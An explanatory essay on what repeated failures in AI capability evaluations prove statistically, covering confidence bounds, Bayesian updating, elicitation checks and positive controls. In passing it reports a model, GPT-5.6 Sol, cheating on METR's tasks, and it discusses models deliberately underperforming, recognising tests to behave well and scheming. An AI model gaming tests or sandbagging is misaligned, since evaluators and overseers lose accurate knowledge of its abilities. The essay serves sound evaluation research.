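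But a trend can't rule out a sudden jump, and catching them is one of the main reasons for testing a new model. Opus 4.6 had twice the estimated horizon of the previous leader, which was only two months older. Lee says it isn't clear whether that acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

The other benchmarks are more direct evidence because they tested Sol itself. Sol may have cheated on some of them too, but undetected cheating would have made it look more capable, so it wouldn't undermine a claim that Sol was not exceptionally capable. Weak elicitation would be a bigger worry, as would benchmarks so easy that the best models all score near the top. The scores also came from the company that wanted to release the model. METR's confidentiality agreement required OpenAI to approve its post, although METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result.

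METR had stronger evidence in its earlier evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It measured a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, and found that this fitted the trend. For Sol, METR had to rely on the trend instead of a measurement.

That is probably enough to conclude that Sol couldn't automate AI research by itself, since doing so would have required it to be far ahead of every earlier model. But it isn't enough to rank Sol against its rivals. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that METR's usual rule put Sol roughly level with Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, whereas counting the cheating runs as successes would have put it far ahead of both.

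## What a run of failures shows statistically

With Sol, METR had to decide which successes to count. On a task beyond human ability, an evaluator may have only failed attempts, and 3,000 failures can be only slightly stronger evidence than 300.

### One task, independent attempts

In the simplest case, a model attempts one fixed task *n* times, with the same success rate *p* each time, and the grader makes no mistakes. The chance that every attempt fails is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were 1%, 300 attempts would all fail only about 5% of the time, so a rate of 1% or more is doubtful after 300 failures. Statisticians usually use 5% as the cutoff and would say that these failures rule out rates of 1% or more with 95% confidence.

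To find the line for any *n*, set the chance of failing every time to 0.05 and take logarithms:

$$n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

This is the rule of three, which works well for a few dozen attempts or more. The table gives exact values and the cost of the attempts at $300 each.

| Failures in a row | Highest success rate still open, at 95% confidence | Cost |
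|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | $300 |
| 3 | 63% | $900 |
| 10 | 26% | $3,000 |
| 300 | 1% | $90,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $900,000 |

GPT-5.6 Sol made one attempt at each Erdős conjecture. For any single conjecture, its failure therefore rules out only success rates above 95%.

The bound applies to the prompt, tools and budget that the evaluator used. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) likewise argues that, in tests for harmful outputs, a different elicitation procedure or scoring rule changes the measured rate without changing the model. The rule of three is therefore compatible with the argument in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) that evaluations can't establish upper bounds on capabilities.

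A success rate below 1% can also be too high for safety. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who can try 1,000 times will almost certainly succeed at least once. To keep the attacker's overall chance of success below 1%, the rate per attempt has to be below about one in 100,000, and showing that takes about 300,000 failures in a row.

### Testing a claim of absence

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) turns this into a formal test. The evaluator starts from a success rate $p_0$ that would be high enough to matter, assumes that the model reaches it, and rejects that assumption only if it would make so few successes very unlikely. "Absent" therefore means "below $p_0$", which is weaker than "impossible". To conclude absence with $p_0$ at 1% and a 5% risk of error, the evaluator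 needs 299 attempts if none succeeds and 473 if one does.

An evaluation is underpowered if it has too few attempts to support its conclusion even when the conclusion is true. For example, 100 attempts are too few to show that a model's success rate is below 1%, even if the model can never do the task, because a model with a 1% success rate would fail all 100 attempts 37% of the time.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings are underpowered at the thresholds their policy claims imply. Their abstract doesn't name the evaluations, so the claim is hard to assess, but Kaur's figures for eight safety test suites make it plausible. Seven of the eight have enough prompts to rule out a harm rate of 1%. Ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts, and the largest suite has 2,100. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% would give no harmful answers to the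 520 prompts in the AdvBench suite 59% of the time. Kaur took the harm rates from published estimates instead of measuring them on each suite, and most of the suites test what a model is willing to say rather than what it is able to do.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also propose using the sequential probability ratio test, which they say needs up to 40% fewer attempts on average when the capability is absent. The test compares two possible success rates, say 1% and 0.1%, as the results come in. Each failure slightly favours the lower rate, and each success strongly favours the higher one. For error rates of 5%, the evaluator stops when the results are 19 times as probable under one rate as under the other.

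With these numbers, the test clears a model after 326 failures in a row, and each success adds about 255 attempts to that requirement. Testing a model with a true success rate of 0.1% takes a little over 400 attempts on average. That is about a third fewer than an ordinary test with similar error rates, which takes 628 attempts and allows two successes. The reduction comes from handling occasional successes efficiently. If every attempt fails, any stopping rule still needs at least 299 attempts to exclude a rate of 1% at this level of confidence.

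Testing more capabilities raises the chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous one. If a model had ten dangerous capabilities exactly at the threshold, ten separate tests with a 5% error rate would wrongly clear at least one of them about 40% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, which here raises the number of failures required for each capability from 299 to 528. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also cover the Simes correction, which is less strict when several tests give strong results. An evaluator who only wants to claim that the model has none of the ten doesn't need a correction, because if the model has even one, the test for that one will wrongly clear it at most 5% of the time.

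*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) warns that strict corrections such as Bonferroni can hide real risks in studies of how much an AI system helps people do harm. These studies usually start by assuming that the system gives no help, so a stricter standard makes danger harder to detect, whereas in Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's test it makes safety harder to claim. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* also recommends equivalence tests, which check whether the effect lies within limits chosen in advance. A finding of "no significant difference" is much weaker evidence that the effect is small, since a small enough study can miss almost any effect.

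### How likely the procedure was to find the capability

None of these tests gives the probability that the model has the capability. To calculate that, the evaluator needs to start with an estimate from before the test and use Bayes' rule to update it with the results.

Let π be the prior probability that the model has the capability. Let *s* be the chance that the whole procedure, with all its prompts, training and attempts, would reveal the capability if it were there. If the procedure never reports a success for a model that lacks the capability, then

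$$P(\text{capability present} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{\pi(1-s)}{\pi(1-s) + (1-\pi)}.$$

The numerator is the chance that the model has the capability and the procedure misses it. The denominator is that chance plus the chance that the model lacks the capability.

| Chance *s* of revealing the capability | Belief after failure, from 10% | From 50% | From 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50% | 90% |
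| 0.3 | 7% | 41% | 86% |
| 0.7 | 3% | 23% | 73% |
| 0.95 | 0.6% | 5% | 31% |

Suppose a procedure has probability *s* of eliciting a capability if the model has it. An evaluator who starts out 50% confident that the model has the capability should still be 41% confident after the procedure fails if *s* = 0.3, but only 5% confident if *s* = 0.95. Estimating *s* usually requires trying the procedure on models known to have the capability.

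More attempts of the same kind raise *s* only up to a point. Suppose there is a probability *c* that the set-up can bring out the capability at all, and that each attempt then succeeds with probability *p*. After *n* attempts,

$$s = c\left(1 - (1-p)^n\right),$$

which never exceeds *c*. The table uses *c* = 0.3, *p* = 1% and a prior of 50%.

| Failures | Bound on the success rate in this set-up | Belief that the model has the capability |
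|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 49% |
| 100 | 3% | 45% |
| 300 | 1% | 42% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 41% |

Going from 300 failures to 3,000 makes the bound ten times tighter but hardly changes the belief that the model has the capability. After 300 failures, the evaluator is already nearly sure that this set-up doesn't work, but that was the most likely outcome even if the model had the capability. Failures with a different set-up that had its own 30% chance of working would lower the belief much more, to about 33%.

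Failure is also less informative when a procedure often reports success for models without the capability, perhaps because its grader is easy to exploit. If the procedure does this with probability *f*, a failure multiplies the odds that the capability is present by (1 − *s*)/(1 − *f*). Kaur compares two imaginary procedures that both have *s* = 0.9. One failure lowers a 50% belief that the capability is present to 10% if *f* = 0.1, but only to 40% if *f* = 0.85.

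### Attempts that fail for the same reason

The probability *c* accounts for anything the attempts have in common. For example, every attempt may lack the same tool, run out of tokens at the same point, or follow the same misleading hint in the prompt. The model may also recognise the test and underperform every time.

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) shows how much this can matter, using a simple argument about whether an AI system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The evaluator starts at even odds and assumes that a misaligned system would misbehave on 1% of tests, independently each time. After about 1,000 tests without misbehaviour, the odds of misalignment are below one in 20,000. The paper objects that this treats the system's strategy as fixed. If there were even a 10% chance that a misaligned system would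 recognise the tests and behave well on all of them, the odds could never fall below one in ten. The same reasoning applies to tests of a model that may be hiding an ability.

Different tests can also share a blind spot. Google DeepMind has published a safety case, a structured argument for safety, claiming that its models can't scheme against their developers. It relies partly on eleven tests of situational awareness, or how well a model understands its own circumstances. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found that nine of the eleven test the same ability, noticing that a task is impossible without changing a configuration file.

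Suppose a model fails all eleven tests, each of which has a 50% chance of revealing situational awareness if the model has it. If the tests are independent, a 50% prior probability that the model has the ability falls to 0.05%. If the nine similar tests always succeed or fail together, the eleven tests give only three independent chances to find the ability, and the probability falls to 11%.

When attempts overlap only partly, the correction is smaller. If attempts come in groups of *m* with a correlation of ρ within each group, a standard formula divides the number of attempts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. For 300 attempts in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, this leaves the equivalent of 88 independent attempts, and the bound rises from 1% to about 3.4%. Kaur calls this use of the formula a rough approximation, and the evaluator still has to estimate the correlation.

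Kaur also argues that when a tester adapts each prompt to the model's earlier replies, the whole campaign is a single trial, even if it includes a hundred prompts. An RL run is similar, because training changes the model between attempts. Greenblatt and colleagues' expert iteration runs each included 32,000 attempts, but each run counts as only one observation when estimating how often such training finds a capability. Ten failed runs, each started afresh with different random choices, would not rule out a 26% chance that the next one succeeds.

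### Tasks of different difficulty

One failure on each of many tasks is weaker evidence about any single task than the same number of failures on that task alone. Sol's 68 failures on the Erdős conjectures put an upper bound of about 4% on its *average* success rate, at 95% confidence. But the same failures would occur 5% of the time if Sol could solve three of the conjectures in 63% of attempts and the other 65 never. An evaluator who saw only the bound on the average might not expect Sol to solve any of them reliably.

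Repeating the same tasks helps with bad luck on those tasks, but it can't show how the model would do on others. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of uncertainty. With *M* randomly chosen tasks and *N* attempts at each, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{1}{M}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{\text{average of } \rho_i(1-\rho_i)}{N}\right),$$

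where $\rho_i$ is the success rate on task *i* and τ² is the variance of those rates from one task to another. More attempts shrink only the second term.

For example, suppose a model always solves 5% of problems of a certain kind and never solves the rest. If an evaluator picks 20 at random, there is a 36% chance that the model can solve none of them, and then every attempt will fail, whether the evaluator allows one attempt per problem or a thousand. The formula also assumes that tasks are chosen at random. Milletarì and Kundu point out that more attempts can't correct for an unrepresentative selection.

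Differences in difficulty also explain why new successes may keep turning up after a very long search. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) looked at results from small language models on 128 mathematics problems. For any one problem, the chance of failing every time falls exponentially with the number of attempts. Averaged over the problems, it falls much more slowly, because some of them have extremely low success rates. If success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average share of problems still unsolved after *k* attempts each would be

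$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k \, dp = \frac{1}{k+1}.$$

That is 1% after 99 attempts and 0.1% after 999. On a single problem with a success rate of 10%, the chance of failing 99 times in a row is only 0.003%.

A few attempts per problem may not show how many problems a model would solve with more. A model that scores 50% with one attempt per problem may have a 50% chance of solving each one, in which case 100 attempts at each would almost certainly solve them all. Or it may always solve half of the problems and never the others, in which case the score would stay at 50% after 100 attempts.

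*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that this ambiguity can remain with more attempts per problem. If a share $q_0$ of problems stays unsolved after *n* attempts each, the share unsolved after a larger number *k* lies between $q_0^{k/n}$ and $q_0$. With 90% unsolved after ten attempts, the share unsolved after 1,000 could be anything from 0.003% to 90%. Counting how many problems were solved once, twice and so on may narrow this range, but in general it doesn't give an exact share.

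### Failures on the steps of a task

When complete success is too rare to measure, evaluators can test the steps of a task separately. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues introduced a method that divides a dangerous task into milestones and starts the model from a prepared state before each one. On a task with four milestones, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra both failed all ten attempts at every milestone.

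Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, asked what such a record of 40 failures implies about an attacker who keeps trying. They wanted 97.5% confidence that the chance of completing the whole task stays below 1%. The answer depends on what the attacker loses after a failure, where an attempt means one try at one milestone:

| After a failure, the model | Attempts for which the record supports the claim |
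|---|---|
| Starts again from the beginning | At least 169 |
| Keeps the milestones it has passed | 10 |

If all four milestones have the same success rate, the record rules out rates above 8.8%. At that rate, a model that has to start again after a failure has a 0.006% chance, from any given start, of getting the four successes in a row that it needs. If the model keeps its progress instead, it needs only four successes in total, and its chance of getting them in ten attempts is about 0.8%.

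These figures assume that the success rate at a milestone stays within its limit regardless of what happened earlier. Suppose instead that one insight is enough for all four milestones, and that the model has it in 5% of campaigns. If the model starts fresh in each of the 40 prepared tests, all of them would fail about 13% of the time. But the model would complete the whole task in 5% of campaigns, five times the 1% limit. The states that evaluators prepare may also differ from the ones a model reaches by itself. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite a finding by Højmark and colleagues that milestone-based estimates can understate how often a model completes the whole task.

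### Forecasting rare successes

An evaluator can sometimes estimate how often a behavior will occur before ever seeing it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this for harmful outputs in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A company may test a model on a thousand prompts and then receive billions from users, so a prompt too rare to appear in the test may well appear later.

Their method relies on the fact that a failed attempt can still come close. For each prompt, they measure the elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's response shows the behaviour. A prompt that works once in 10,000 attempts will probably fail in a test, but it is more worrying than one that works once in a billion. The method has three steps:

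1. It converts each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*.
2. It takes the ten highest scores and fits a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of how rare such a high score is.
3. It extends the line to estimate the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set of prompts.

Suppose the best prompt in a hundred has an elicitation probability of 0.0006%, and the best in a thousand has 0.25%. The negative logarithms of these probabilities are about 12 and 6, so a tenfold increase in prompts has halved the negative logarithm. If that continues, it will be 3 for the best prompt in 10,000, which is a probability of 5%, and 1.5 for the best in 100,000, which is 22%.

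Jones and colleagues tried this on several Claude models, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they predicted the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), so some misses were very large. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous errors, because they make a model look safer than it is. This happened in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

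The extrapolation assumes that later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. An attacker who learns from failed attempts, or a user with a new kind of prompt, would break that assumption. The test must also include enough extreme cases for the line to continue in the same direction. With only ten points, one unusual prompt can tilt it. Jones and colleagues checked predictions up to three orders of magnitude beyond their tests, so predictions for billions of prompts are less certain.

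Finding the elicitation probabilities is harder for tasks beyond human ability. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues chose a specific harmful output and calculated its probability directly from the model's token probabilities, so the model never had to produce it. This can't be done for the proof of an open conjecture, because nobody has the proof. The alternative is to sample many responses to each prompt and count the successes. They also tried this on a smaller scale, with some success. But if every attempt at every conjecture fails, all the estimated probabilities are zero, and there is no trend to extrapolate.

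## How to tell whether the elicitation was strong enough to trust a failure

Before trusting a failure, an evaluator needs reason to think that the same procedure would have succeeded if the model had the capability. More failures with the same set-up can't provide that reason. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities that doesn't describe the elicitation is only a claim about a testing configuration. To learn about the model itself, the evaluator can try the procedure on capabilities the model is known to have, test the model on similar tasks that people can do, put more effort into elicitation, or find out why the attempts failed.

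### Planting a capability and looking for it

A positive control runs the procedure on a model that certainly has the capability, such as a password-locked one. Clymer, writing for Redwood Research, builds on Greenblatt and colleagues' work and describes the method in four steps:

1. Set up one situation that stands in for the test and another that stands in for real use.
2. Build a model that does badly in the first and well in the second.
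3. Apply the elicitation procedure in the first situation only.
4. Check whether the result predicts how well the model does in the second.

The evaluator then repeats this with different models and situations. The share of controls in which the procedure works estimates *s*, the chance that the procedure would reveal a capability that is present. If it works in all *n* controls, the 95% lower confidence bound on *s* is $0.05^{1/n}$. The last column of the table shows the result of Bayes' rule with *s* set to this bound.

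| Controls, all successful | Lowest *s* still open | Belief that the model has the capability after a failure, from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 31% |
| 10 | 74% | 21% |
| 20 | 86% | 12% |
| 59 | 95% | 5% |

These figures assume that the controls are independent and resemble the real case. Twenty copies of one model, all locked in the same way, are closer to a single control.

METR's March 2024 elicitation guidelines also suggest a simpler control: running the procedure on a familiar model (GPT-4, at the time) and checking that it scores about as expected. This catches broken software, but a procedure that works for GPT-4 may still work poorly for a newer model.

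One weakness of planted capabilities is that researchers designed all these models to underperform, while in practice a model may underperform for other reasons. Clymer thinks a few varied examples would largely settle whether this matters, because he expects elicitation to work about equally well whatever the cause. The experiments on locked models give some reason to doubt that, since which methods worked depended on how the researchers had made the lock.

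He also points out that controls, however varied, can only show that elicitation recovers performance up to a level somebody has already observed. Researchers can't deliberately hide an ability unless someone has already elicited it from some model, because otherwise they wouldn't know it was there.

However, the observed level can exceed what people can demonstrate. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* describes an open mathematical problem that GPT-5.4 Pro solved when two outsiders, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, gave it the problem. When Epoch then ran the problem in its own test software, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all solved it at least some of the time. As long as a model hasn't seen the solution, the problem can serve as a positive control that no person could have supplied before GPT-5.4 Pro solved it.

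GPT-6 Astra's solutions to problems 74 and 126 are a similar control for the Erdős test. They show that a proof about an open conjecture can get through the software and the checker for less than $300, so the other four models' failures can't be explained by the test being impossible to pass. But the set-up may still have suited Astra better than it suited those models.

### Success on tasks that people can do

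If a model fails at a task beyond human ability, its results on easier tasks of the same kind show whether the rest of the test works. METR expects success rates close to 100% on the easiest tasks, falling to almost zero on the hardest. A low score on fairly easy tasks suggests a problem with the elicitation, such as the model not understanding how to use its tools.

For mathematics, the best comparison is with problems that somebody has solved but not published, because they are known to have solutions and the model can't have memorised them. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a project, First Proof, that collects such problems from mathematicians' own research. In its second round, the organisers ran four AI systems on ten problems, and expert referees passed at least one answer for each of seven problems. If a model does well on problems like these but fails on open conjectures, the cause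 is probably something particular to the conjectures, such as greater difficulty.

Similar tasks can also show which part of a long task goes wrong. In the Erdős test, a model may have found a proof and failed only to write it in Lean. OpenAI's October release settled many of the 17 conjectures solved since August, and Epoch AI's results page links to the release's Lean proofs and papers. An evaluator could give GPT-5.6 Sol one of those papers and see whether it can produce the Lean proof for $300. If it can't, its original failure on that conjecture is very weak evidence about whether it could find the argument.

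Researchers have already checked some of the software in this way. The agent in the Erdős test could hand work to copies of itself and search 476,000 mathematics papers. On OEIS Open, a set of 492 open conjectures about number sequences, neither feature changed accuracy compared with a basic agent. This suggests a more elaborate agent wouldn't have helped much on those conjectures, but the Erdős conjectures are probably harder and may depend more on the literature.

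### When more effort stops helping

If a model's score stops rising as the evaluator puts more resources into the test, its failures are less likely to be due to weak elicitation. In February, METR (2026) applied this check to a test of Claude Opus 4.5 running in Claude Code, Anthropic's software for programming agents. Each run had a budget of 8 million tokens. METR plotted the score the model would have had at every smaller budget, counting any unfinished run as a failure. The curve hadn't clearly levelled off by 8 million, so METR repeated the test with 32 million tokens. The preliminary time horizon barely changed, and METR concluded that the budget probably wasn't a big factor.

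A curve like this isn't quite the same as a set of runs with different budgets, because a model that is shown its budget may pace its spending. In the Erdős test, the pricing mistake meant Astra was still shown about $140 left when it had actually spent $300. Adamczewski and Bloom say Astra might have behaved differently if it had been shown the true figure.

In their results, the curve was still rising at the budget limit. Astra's official score was 2 of the 68 conjectures, but Epoch AI reports 5 over all its attempts. The table gives the number of conjectures by the cost of the cheapest solution Astra found.

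| Cost of the attempt | Conjectures that Astra solved at or below this cost |
|---|---|
| $100 | 1 |
| $300 | 2 |
| $400 | 3 |
| $500 | 4 |
| $700 | 5 |

This effort curve is only rough, because the budgets, the set-up and the number of attempts all varied. Still, three of the five known solutions cost more than the official limit, so Astra's failures at $300 were poor evidence about what it could do for $700.

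The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, and all the attempts together cost over $220,000. The benchmark run had already found one of the three additional solutions, to problem 1, but at a cost above the limit. The remaining $200,000 or so yielded only two more solutions, and an evaluator with ordinary funding would probably have stopped before finding them.

Even a curve that has levelled off can be misleading. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules, and the score depends on how few actions a model needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores from the same day in September 2026 for two harnesses (the software that connects the model to the games). The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning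 between requests and condenses long histories instead of losing them.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

On the Standard harness, going from medium to high effort added 16 points, but the next two increases added less than 5 points each. Astra scored 96.7% on the other harness with no reasoning effort, yet someone who saw only the Standard results might reasonably have guessed that its limit was below 70%. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000 and the 62.7% run about $26,000, so higher spending doesn't explain the higher score.

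The plateau showed that more reasoning within the Standard harness wouldn't help much, but not whether a different harness would. ARC Prize has good reason to keep the Standard harness, because it tests every company's model under the same minimal conditions. That makes 62.7% the better figure for comparing models and 99.9% the better one for judging what Astra can do.

A new harness doesn't always make so much difference. When METR compared Claude Code with its own much simpler harness, Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of statistical resamples for Opus 4.5. For GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex harness beat METR's in only 14.5%. It is hard to know in advance how much a new harness will help, so a plateau is more convincing when the evaluator has also tried at least one quite different set-up.

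### Finding out why the attempts failed

OpenAI had found the cause of the ARC-AGI-3 problem two months earlier by looking at failed attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%, which was surprising for a model that had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that Sol spent a long time on each move and made little progress. The harness was deleting Sol's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Fixing both problems raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its models, but ARC Prize's results for Astra support the diagnosis.

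METR's guidelines give a procedure for this kind of diagnosis. They sort failures into those that a little more elicitation would fix, those that it might not, and a group in between.

| Kind of failure | Example | What to do if it appears in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The software cuts off part of the instructions, or the model gives up with plenty of budget left | Fix it and run the task again, patch it and continue, or count the run as a success |
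| Trade-off | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or let it stand after trying a general fix on practice tasks |
| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea | Let it stand after trying to fix it on practice tasks |

The evaluator first works on a separate set of practice tasks, fixing the most important causes of failure one at a time. The evaluator stops when no spurious failures remain and they have dealt with every major cause or, if new ones keep appearing, the top five. After the final test, the evaluator reads every run that fell short of the best score and records why. They should also be able to state that they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically. Ideally, a second team then tries to find one.

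On tasks beyond human ability, spurious failures are the easiest kind to recognise. METR describes the ones that come from a model's habits as mistakes that tend to recur in the same direction and that an attentive person without special expertise could spot and correct. For example, someone who doesn't understand a conjecture can still notice that a model stopped working on it after ten minutes. If the conjecture is open, the evaluator has to run the task again rather than count the failed run as a success, because the model may still be unable to solve the problem once the mistake is corrected.

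Real failures are much harder to identify, since a reviewer may not be able to tell whether an abandoned line of argument was promising. Reviewers can also misclassify failures on ordinary tasks. METR lists difficulty using information from earlier in the task as a real failure, and Sol's attempts at ARC-AGI-3 would have looked like an example. A reviewer who read the transcripts but didn't check the harness could easily have blamed the model.

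The way an attempt ended also doesn't show why it failed. Nearly all of Astra's failed attempts in the scored Erdős run reached the spending limit without a verified proof. Astra may have been close to a finished Lean proof in some of them and had no useful idea in others. A larger budget would mostly help the attempts that were close.

METR called the recommendations in its guidelines "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It hadn't yet carried out a full evaluation using them, or confirmed by experiment that the kinds of failure behave as described.

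### What testers and developers do now

METR's more recent work follows parts of the guidelines. In the February comparison, it read the transcripts of tasks where Claude Code or Codex did much worse than METR's own software. In some cases, the scoring code had rejected correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored them. For its evaluation of Sol, METR (2026) received the model's raw reasoning and a guide from OpenAI on setting up Codex. Such access makes it easier to see why a run failed and to avoid settings that hold the model back.

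The UK's AI Security Institute has a checklist for its own elicitation experiments. Researchers set a baseline, run a pilot study, fix glaring failures and try every prompting technique that might help. They also report attempts that didn't work, so colleagues don't repeat them.

In its experiments, the institute also considers the skills and resources of the people who might misuse a model. Clymer suggests comparing these directly with the testers' own. A team of 100 full-time contractors is probably larger and more skilled than all the lone terrorists who might use a model, so if the team fails, that is good evidence that the terrorists would fail too. The team's failure is much weaker evidence about what the whole open-source community could achieve.

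Developers don't always explain why their elicitation is good enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines one framework that promises to use prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tools. It finds that the framework gives no empirical argument that these methods are sufficient and doesn't link them to the effort an attacker might make.

Negative findings can also rest on little testing when a model is too capable for the available tests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines Anthropic's conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers. The model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the conclusion depended mainly on a survey of 16 staff. People who work with a model every day may have tried more ways of using it than any benchmark does. But a survey can't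 show whether they would have noticed an ability that their usual prompts don't elicit.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also reports that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reaches the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that developers should present capability results as lower bounds and publish the elicitation conditions with them, so that others can see what the developer didn't try.

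### Clymer's argument for an upper bound

Clymer sets out what a developer would have to show before treating the score after fine-tuning as close to the model's best. He uses "underperformance" for any behaviour that keeps a model's test score below what it could achieve in real use, such as an aversion to harmful tasks or a habit of answering as a person would. The argument has three premises:

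1. If the model underperforms on the test tasks, it also underperforms on the training tasks.
2. The training signal punishes underperformance, through a lower reward or a higher loss.
3. Where the signal punishes underperformance, training removes it.

The first premise is easiest to defend for behaviour that appears on all kinds of problems. Suppose an evaluator trains a model on solved problems and tests it on open conjectures. If the model writes its proofs carelessly, it will probably do so on both, and training can correct it. But if the model gives up only on problems it recognises as famous and unsolved, it will never do so during training, so training can't correct it. Randomly assigning some of the conjectures to the training set wouldn't fix this, because nobody has solutions to them and the model may never earn a reward on them.

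The second premise fails if the signal comes from human demonstrations and the model's best work is better than the demonstrator's. It also fails if the signal comes from human graders who can't tell the model's best work from something worse.

A proof checker avoids both problems, but the premise can still fail when success is very rare. If every rollout in a group scores zero, a low-effort attempt gets the same score as a serious one that nearly worked, so training doesn't penalize the low-effort attempt until another attempt succeeds.

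Clymer defends the third premise by arguing that many kinds of underperformance are simple. A model needs very few examples to stop refusing requests, and the password experiments had a similar result for hidden abilities. This reasoning doesn't apply to a model that has the knowledge for a proof but is bad at searching for one, since there may be no simple rule for fixing its search.

Training may also miss rare underperformance. If a model does badly on 5 of 1,000 training tasks, correcting this raises its average score by at most half a percentage point, which is easy to mistake for noise. The shortfall hardly matters in an ordinary product, but it matters a great deal if success on any one of the five tasks would be dangerous. Clymer accepts that elicitation needn't remove all underperformance, as long as the developer leaves a safety margin.

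A model that deliberately underperforms can behave exactly like one that lacks the ability, so *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) concludes that behavioural tests alone can't put an upper bound on a model's ability unless the model cooperates.

When people can neither demonstrate nor judge a task, the second premise has no support, so a failure after fine-tuning doesn't put an upper bound on the model's capability. Part of the argument still holds if there is a reliable checker. If the model earns rewards on related problems, training can probably remove simple habits that also affect its work on the unsolved ones. If it still fails after that, those habits probably aren't the reason, but it might succeed with a better search.

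### One negative finding, from weak to strong

In an invented example, a company announces that its new model can't settle open problems in graph theory. At first, its only evidence is that the model failed once at each of 30 problems, with one prompt and a budget of $300. This evidence is very weak because any fault in the set-up affects every attempt, and one failure per problem rules out very little.

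The company then reads the transcripts. In 12 of the 30, the model noted that the problem was open, summarised what people had tried and stopped. The company adds a sentence to the prompt asking for a full solution even if the problem is open, and runs everything again. The model now uses its whole budget each time but still solves nothing. The finding is a little stronger, because the company has removed one spurious cause of failure.

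Next, the company asks graph theorists for 40 problems they have solved but not published. The model solves 30. It also translates nine of ten written proofs of recent results into Lean within the budget. The tools, the checker and the translation into Lean are therefore unlikely to explain most of the failures on the open problems.

To test the effect of effort, the company raises the budget per attempt to $600 and then $1,200. The score on the unpublished problems rises from 75% to 85% and then stays there, and a second harness built by another team gives about the same result. The company then makes 20 attempts at each open problem with the $1,200 budget, and all of them fail. For each problem, this rules out success rates above about 14% in that set-up. The attempts on all the open problems cost up to $720,000 in total.

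The company now trains the model with RL on solved problems, and it still can't settle any of the open ones. To find out how strong this evidence is, an outside team applies the whole procedure to 20 other models known to have hidden skills in graph theory, some locked with passwords and some altered in other ways. The procedure recovers the skill in 18 of them. This puts *s* at about 90%, with 95% confidence that it is at least 72%. If these 20 models are a fair guide to the new one, someone who started out 50% sure that the new model had the capability should now be between 9% and 22% sure.

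They may not be, because of Clymer's limit. The hidden skills were all ones that somebody had already observed, and most involved problems people can solve. An ability to settle open problems could be harder to bring out, and the company hasn't measured how much harder. It would do better to announce that the model settled none of these 30 problems with the methods it tried, within a stated budget and number of attempts, and to publish the details so that others can try to get better results.

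If another system later settles one of the 30, the company will have a control of the right difficulty. It can give the old model the first part of the new proof and see whether the model can finish it, as long as the proof isn't in the model's training data. If the model can finish from a short hint, it was closer to the capability than its failures suggested.
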